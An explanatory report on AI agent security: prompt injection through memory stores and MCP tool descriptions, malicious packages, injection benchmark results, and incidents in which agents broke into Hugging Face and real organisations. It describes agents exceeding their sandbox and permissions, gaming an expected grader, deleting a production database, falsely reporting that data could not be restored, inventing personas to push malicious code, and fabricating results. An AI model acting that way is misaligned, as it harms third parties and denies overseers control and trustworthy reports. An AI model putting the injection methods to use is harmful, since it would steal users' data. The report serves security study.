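A language model doesn't remember a conversation after it ends, because the text was only in its input and each new session starts with a fresh input. Products that appear to remember save notes in a file or database outside the model and copy the relevant ones into the input of later sessions. A hostile note in that store will re-enter the input every time the software selects it, even if the email or page it came from is gone.

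One successfully written note gives the attacker many chances, whereas an instruction in an email that the assistant reads once gives only one. Suppose the software selects the note in 10% of sessions, and the model acts on it in 20% of those. The note then has a 2% chance of working in any one session. As with repeated attacks, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of sessions, reaching 87% over a hundred independent sessions.

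The note also loses its origin. An email from a stranger comes with the sender's address, so a developer can mark it as untrusted. If the assistant saves a sentence from that email, the sentence may later appear as one of the assistant's own notes about the user's preferences, and the model then has less basis for treating it as untrusted. Developers could record each note's source and pass it to the model with the note, but they have to plan for that when they build the memory.

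In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could make the ChatGPT app save a memory with an instruction to send the user's later messages to his server. OpenAI closed the route used to send the messages.

Rehberger's attack reached the memory through outside content. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Shen Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, a method that lets an ordinary user reach it. The agents in the paper save each question with the reasoning that led to the answer. When a similar question arrives, the software retrieves some of these records and shows them to the model as examples to imitate. Users share the memory, so one person's records affect another person's answers.

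The attacker can only ask questions and can't edit the store. Each question mentions a chosen subject, such as a certain patient, and includes extra text that leads the model to reason its way to a different subject. The agent saves that faulty reasoning. The attacker keeps asking with less and less of the extra text, and the earlier records help the model make the same mistake. Eventually the store contains harmless-looking questions paired with faulty reasoning. When a doctor asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records, copies their logic and fetches the second patient's data.

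Dong and colleagues got the malicious records into memory in more than 95% of attempts. On most of their datasets, over 70% of the victims' questions then produced the wrong result. These rates are high for an attacker with no special access, but they depend on the attacker and victim sharing a memory, which is plausible for an agent that a whole hospital uses. If a personal assistant keeps a separate store for each user, an attacker would have to reach it through the user's mail or browsing instead. An agent with thousands of good records about the same patient might also retrieve those instead of the planted ones.

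### Instructions in a tool's description

In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. The software puts all this into the model's input at the start of a session so that the model can request the right tool. The description is therefore another text written by an outsider, and the model receives it in every session, even if it never uses the tool.

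Invariant Labs, a security company, showed in April 2025 how an attacker can steal data through a tool's description. Its researchers built a tool that adds two numbers. In the description, they also instructed the model to read a file containing the user's secret login key and include the contents as an extra input when calling the tool. The coding assistant they tested, Cursor, did so. The tool returned the correct sum, and the approval window showed the user only a shortened version of the request that left out the key.

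They described two variations. In the first, a server shows a harmless description while the user decides whether to approve it, then changes the text afterwards. Many programs didn't check for such changes. In the second, a server's description refers to tools from another provider. For example, the description for a trivia server might say that all email has to go to a certain address, and the model may then misuse a legitimate mail tool from another company. The user could inspect every action of the trivia server and find nothing wrong.

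A user who installs a hostile server on their own machine is usually already compromised, since the server can often read their files directly and hardly needs to trick a model into doing it. A server that runs elsewhere on the internet has no access to those files, but its description gives it a way to use the model's access. Invariant Labs' work was a demonstration and doesn't show how often anyone has tried this on real users.

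### Packages that contain malicious code

Most developers install tools as packages from public registries, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore put malicious code in a package without having to manipulate the model.

The package postmark-mcp let AI agents send mail through the email service Postmark. Someone unconnected with the company had published it under the company's name. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the next, released in September 2025, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi Security discovered the attack, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that 300 organisations were affected. The estimate assumes that about a fifth of the downloads were in active use, so it is little more than an informed guess, and no list of victims exists.

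Even an agent that resists every prompt injection would have offered no protection, because the model correctly addressed the email to one recipient and the package added a second. Carefully reviewing the package before installing it would also not have protected a customer who allowed automatic updates, because the early versions were clean.

LiteLLM, a library that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single interface, is a far bigger target. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it has more than 95 million downloads a month. Because of its role, it tends to have access to the keys for several paid services. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they stayed up for about 40 minutes before the Python package registry quarantined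 them.

LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses, and LiteLLM believes the compromise began there. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) reports that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed a token, a kind of password for programs, which the attacker used to upload the new versions of LiteLLM. The malware in them started automatically. According to Paganini, it looked for login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, among other things. It also had components for spreading through a company's servers and installing a lasting backdoor.

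Press accounts disagree about how much of this an autonomous bot did. LiteLLM and the GitLab advisory trace the compromise to Trivy and the exposed token, and Paganini attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. Anyone with the token could have uploaded the two versions by hand. If a bot took part, it was most likely in the earlier breach of Trivy. A bot's involvement in the LiteLLM attack is unconfirmed.

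It is hard to say how many people the attack hurt. The package is downloaded 95 million times a month, or about 88,000 times in an average 40 minutes. The number of victims must be much smaller, because projects set to use an older version would have been spared and a single company's build servers can download a package hundreds of times a day. The advisory sensibly tells anyone who installed and ran the malicious versions to assume that their credentials have leaked and to replace them, but this doesn't show how many thefts took place.

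### Attempts and losses outside the laboratory

Google has made the most systematic search for prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Most of the hits were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used the Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the remaining passages.

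Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include certain information, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Other owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few injections were meant to steal data, and they were crude. One was plainly an experiment by the site's owner. Several pages contained commands to delete every file on the reader's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

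The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This widely cited figure is good evidence that people are attempting these attacks, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Three months is also a short period, and a few people experimenting could have caused the increase if the total was small. The search missed injections with unusual wording, which presumably include the more skilful ones, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all email.

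Forcepoint's researchers examined similar material and agreed that there were no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But they found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some people use shared tools for injections, as Help Net Security notes. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, also reports injections from the live web.

Attackers have also tried to fool security software. In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network and uses AI to look for harmful ones, found scripts with hidden text meant to mislead that check. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the discovery and later tests in which its researchers planted similar text to see how it affected various models. The technique suits criminals who already have a malicious program to hide, because they lose nothing by adding a few sentences for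 the AI that inspects it.

So far, the two cases in which malicious material demonstrably reached real customers, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM, both relied on code. Researchers created the most impressive injections, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and reported them. Criminals may find phishing and stolen passwords easier. Google similarly suggests that injection used to be difficult and that hijacked systems often couldn't carry out the attacker's wishes reliably. It expects both to change as agents improve and attackers automate their work.

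No theft by injection has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim could easily fail to notice one. An EchoLeak attack would have looked like an image that didn't load. A ShadowLeak attack might have left a record only on OpenAI's servers. A company that finds its data for sale may be unable to tell that an email to an assistant caused the theft.

### How often current models follow hidden instructions

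Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, gives unusually detailed results. For coding and for tasks on a computer screen, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its injections by trial and error. Professional testers wrote the attacks for web browsing. Here are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

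| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | No attempts; no scenarios |

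In the scenario figures, a scenario counts as lost if any attempt succeeded. The safeguards were probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic used its auto mode, which adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

Fewer than one in 150 coding attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The successes were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios. This is clearest in the screen-based test, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a user whose task resembles a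 vulnerable scenario.

None of the 1,290 attack attempts against browsing with auto mode succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.2% per attempt would produce no successes in about one of every 13 such tests, so a small risk may remain. However, Anthropic let the attackers work on the exact test scenarios and try repeatedly without anyone noticing, advantages that most real attackers lack.

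Different developers' models are easier to compare on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen from a public competition because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
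| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark uses fixed attacks that the companies involved in it know about, so a new attack written for a particular model could succeed much more often.

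Anthropic has an obvious interest in a table with its own models at the top. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its own public tracker, which put Google slightly ahead. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, 94.3%. The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The order of the leaders means little unless each model's safeguard settings are known, but no plausible difference in settings explains a gap between 2% and 94%.

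Gray Swan does business with AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia ranked last, which gives this account some credibility.

The best models have quickly become more resistant to these attacks. VentureBeat reports that, in the browsing test without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, which appeared in May 2026. Two months later, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.70%. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the new model is more resistant still. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, with a caveat about how readily the model follows malicious instructions.

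Progress has been uneven, however. Claude Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 in coding, but when browsing without safeguards it was hijacked in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. In the screen-based test, Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5. A more capable model isn't always harder to fool, and a good result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

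Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reported. The perfect coding score may not hold against a stronger attacker. Shade later succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against the newer Opus 4.8, probably because Shade had improved rather than because the model had become worse.

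Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for quick, repetitive work, resisted adaptive attackers about as well as the company's strongest models. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

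OpenAI's progress is harder to follow from its own publications. VentureBeat points out that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. The card gives a robustness score, which can't be compared with a success rate for new attacks.

The weakest results in Gray Swan's tracker came mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs such a model on its own servers doesn't get probes or filters from the developer, so it has none unless it builds or buys them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, thinks these customers need to know how a model behaves by default. He also warns that attackers have begun to use long passages that resemble computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

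## How automated action turns a fault or a hijack into damage

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow a hidden instruction, and every model makes mistakes. The resulting harm depends on what the system is connected to. A hijacked agent and a faulty one use the same permissions, so the same few factors determine the harm in both cases.

### What sets the size of the damage

A system's permissions, meaning what it is technically able to read, change, send or spend, limit the damage it can do. If the bank caps the email assistant's payments at £200 a day, neither an attacker nor a bug can make it pay out more. An instruction such as "never spend more than £200" doesn't guarantee this, because the model may fail to follow it.

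Technical limits can also be weaker than they look. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, which runs commands from an approved list without asking the user. An attacker who tampered with Cursor's environment could make a harmless command on the list launch the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because it included the command the attacker needed.

The faster a system acts, the more damage it can do before somebody steps in. If a clerk pays 10 forged invoices an hour and a colleague notices after two hours, the company has made 20 bad payments. An AI assistant that pays one forged invoice every five seconds would have made 1,440 in that time, and the colleague would have to notice within 100 seconds to keep the number down to 20.

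The company may be able to undo some of this. Banks sometimes return a transfer, and most mail programs keep deleted messages for a while, but nobody can make a leaked bank statement private again.

Finally, other systems may act on an assistant's output. An assistant that only summarises invoices can in effect spend money if an accounting program pays whatever the summaries list, though nothing in the assistant's own settings shows this. Shared components create a similar hidden risk. Dozens of frameworks for building agents, including CrewAI and Microsoft's GraphRAG, rely on LiteLLM, so a malicious release could reach users who have never heard of LiteLLM.

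### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Its users couldn't write there, but they could choose where the compiler saved debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

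The email assistant can go wrong in the same way. A stranger who emails a forged invoice can't access the user's bank account, but the assistant can. If the model follows the email's instruction, the assistant pays with the user's login. The bank can confirm that this login may make payments, but it can't tell that the request came from a stranger.

A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler by having it save debugging output with the user's authority instead of its own. This works because the compiler receives the file name separately, as something the user supplied. A language model receives its owner's request and a stranger's email without that separation, so it can't reliably tell whose authority to use for an action.

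Ordinary servers can be confused deputies too. The Teams server in EchoLeak was one because it would fetch any outside address on request. AI agents have since exploited several other such servers without anyone telling them to.

### A deletion without an attacker

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to change nothing for the time being, but it could still write to the production database, which held the real records, and it deleted that database. It also made up thousands of records and told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the old ones.

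Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent. He tried the restoration even though the agent had reported that it would not work, and it succeeded. A faulty system's report on whether its damage is reversible is unreliable, and this one could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

OWASP uses the case to argue that companies can't leave safety and security to separate teams, according to Help Net Security. Nobody attacked Replit's agent, but an attacker who hijacked it with a hidden instruction could have deleted the same database. No technical control was in place to enforce Lemkin's order to change nothing, against either a fault or an attack.

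### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

A year later, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. On the same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research published their own findings after spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

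Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

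The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without a direct internet connection. They could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, using one shared set of credentials. Artifactory could fetch material from outside, which made it a potential confused deputy, meaning that an agent could try to make it send requests on the agent's behalf.

Many of the exercises may have no solution. There are 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent stuck on such a task would search its surroundings for another way to pass. Some agents noticed traces of others in Artifactory and began leaving messages there in folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000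 messages and files this way, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and they went to Hugging Face for clues about how it would work.

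On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them on. The next morning the agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server. The server opened those files using its own permissions and returned the contents, including credentials for live systems. That afternoon another agent got the server to run commands. Less than 13 hours after running code in one small part of the system, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

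According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, 12 days after they had reached the internet. An alert about activity in OpenAI's systems led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

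OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After finding on 5 July that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, staff took it offline, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and they soon found another flaw that gave them fuller access.

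Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also says they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that clues about the grader mattered more, which fits better with the agents already knowing how to produce the flags. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the team say they can't rule out that some of its analysis was misleading.

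### Three organisations that didn't notice

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own security test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six runs (about one in 23,500) had ended in break-ins at three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started its review in late July and found all three incidents within two days. It managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

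In each test, Anthropic asked the model to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually noted in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

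Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry. It needed an email address to register, and after failing to get money for a phone number, it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The malicious code stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

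The damage spread to that company, which Mythos 5 hadn't chosen as a target, because other people's software automatically acted on the package it had published. PyPI's security system ended the damage by automatically removing the package.

The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says it may be a sign of progress that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns against concluding much from three cases. The scenarios also differed, so there is very little evidence for even that cautious reading.

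### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. In 122 runs with seven models, it had asked agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

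Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, so the Mythos 5 actions must have come from nine of its 43 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents used what it had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent failures.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. It proposed a change to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

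AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team contained it within about an hour. In all three cases, the activity took far longer to detect than to stop.

Outside evaluators have since seen similar behaviour in simulations from GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card describes these tests, in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. However, Socket also quotes OpenAI's own finding that Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the less flattering outside results.

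Both findings may be accurate, since they come from different tests. But the outside results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that Astra stays within its limits.

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't show how often a product on sale would do such things, because the hacking filters were off. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. These are the developers' own claims. The filters also look for hacking, so they would probably do little about an office agent that deletes the wrong records, as Replit's did.

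### How one agent's error spreads to others

The Hugging Face attack grew partly because agents took on work from one another. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but would help the group. A few ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

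Agents can also pass on information and access without messaging each other directly. In the AISI tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

When agents are set up to work as a team, each must decide how much to check the others' work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a four-player game. Each player knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes when someone volunteers the complete password. A player can pay a coin to check another player's puzzle. Volunteering a wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a player at random. Three players ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth.

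The model played a series of games and could remember earlier ones. For comparison, Chen also ran each model without that memory. Here is the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Fourth player always right | Fourth player wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
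| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% when the fourth player was reliable. These counts cover checks on the whole team, so the player's good record made the models less careful in general.

This could matter a great deal when agents pass work from one to the next. Suppose three agents in a row each check half of what they receive, and a check always catches an error. One error in eight then gets through all three. If each agent cuts its checks by 75%, about two errors in three get through.

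An attacker could exploit this by having a compromised agent behave well at first, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did with its early versions. Chen didn't test that directly, but had the fourth player fail twice after three good games. Opus 4.6 then increased its checks from 1.33 to 2.51 per game, about half its rate with no memory. Two failures in a row also made Opus and Sonnet suspicious of the fourth player for longer than two failures far apart, so an attacker would benefit from spacing failures out.

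Checking everything also worked badly, at least in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever relaxed, and it had the worst score in every series in which the fourth player made mistakes. 99% of its deaths happened because nobody had volunteered. However, the game penalizes hesitation severely, and an office that delays a payment by an hour loses much less. Chen ran only five series per model with the reliable player, so the differences between the four capable models mean little.

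### How much misconfiguration explains

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This view has good support in the case of Irregular's tests. An OpenAI model also attacked a real website there, because the fictional target's name matched a real domain and the connection was open. Since two developers' models made the same mistake in the same environment, the environment is the likely cause.

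Willison takes a similar view of the AISI incident, finding the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had open internet access and disabled filters. AISI concedes that it never told the agents how they could use the internet, and that a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. OpenAI's agents also had unsolvable tasks and shared credentials, and OpenAI staff restarted the tests within two days of finding a serious breach.

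But misconfiguration explains the agents' access better than it explains their actions. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and got out through previously unknown flaws. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after its reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded again that everything was simulated. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

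Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social network, but the site had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and earned a reward. The tendency is not limited to one developer's models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in another set of AISI security tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. One of the investigators who worked at OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a piece written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence.

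The misconfiguration argument is also less reassuring because ordinary companies often misconfigure their systems. Replit's customer had an agent that could write to a live database during a freeze, and he wasn't running a hacking test. Irregular specialises in security testing, yet its open connection went unnoticed for months. That connection would have made no difference if the model could only write text.

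## Deliberate misuse of capable AI systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious operator, but the features that make an agent useful to an honest customer are just as useful to a criminal. An agent can read a company's public pages to learn who works there, plan a break-in step by step, run the tools and then go through the stolen mailbox. Criminals could always hire people for this work, so the main change is that an agent costs less.

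Suppose one fraud attempt in a hundred succeeds and brings in £2,000, so the average attempt brings in £20. If each attempt takes an hour of labour at £25 an hour, the fraud loses money. If an AI agent can make each attempt for £1, the fraudster gains an average of £19 per attempt and has reason to target everyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the same effect in hacking. Costs have fallen while the possible gains are about the same, so attackers now pursue targets that previously weren't worth the effort.

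### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

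Human operators chose the targets and had built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

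The operators mostly stepped in to approve the next stage, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, or the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and pattern of the requests, which at their peak came several times a second, faster than a person could type them. The estimate covers hands-on work and presumably leaves out the skill needed to choose targets and build the program.

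Claude also gave its operators false results. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have credentials that didn't work or to have discovered information that was already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably small where a program can do the checking, such as testing whether a password works, but judging whether a document is worth stealing is harder to automate.

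The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to get under way, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

### How much of this outsiders could check

Investigators' reports on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or file fingerprints, so that other companies can search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic included none for GTG-1002. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticizes the lack of detail. The news site BleepingComputer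 asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database.

Beaumont's point about the techniques is a weak objection, because Anthropic had already written that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Its claim was that an AI had operated them. The complaint about evidence is much stronger, because readers have only Anthropic's word for the 80 to 90% figure and the link to the Chinese state. The company also has mixed motives. The episode was embarrassing, but it advertised Claude's capabilities, and Anthropic used it to recommend AI for defence.

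Anthropic has since become more open, and its 2026 report lists indicators for many of its cases. There is also some independent evidence that criminals use teams of agents. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker's device inside a customer's network, where about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against commercial security products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the agents produced nearly 80 modules, and that the operator then stole data and deployed ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

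The agents claimed in their notes that they had near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos' analysts found that the evidence didn't fully support this. Anthropic saw the same overclaiming in GTG-1002. The case doesn't confirm the 80 to 90% figure, because these agents were developing tools in a test environment and a person reviewed their work.

### Stolen data and personal records

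In several of the 2026 cases, attackers used AI to process more data than a small gang could have handled. Anthropic banned accounts that it links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. After breaking into a software provider, one affiliate stole data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work, and that such operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into. They gave the AI a general goal and let it work out how to achieve it.

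Attackers can make only limited use of a terabyte of stolen files until they know what the files contain. In a ransomware case that Sophos investigated, the attackers pressured the victim to pay by sending it a detailed analysis of its stolen files, including the personal data in them and the legal risks of a leak. Sophos strongly suspects that an AI wrote the analysis.

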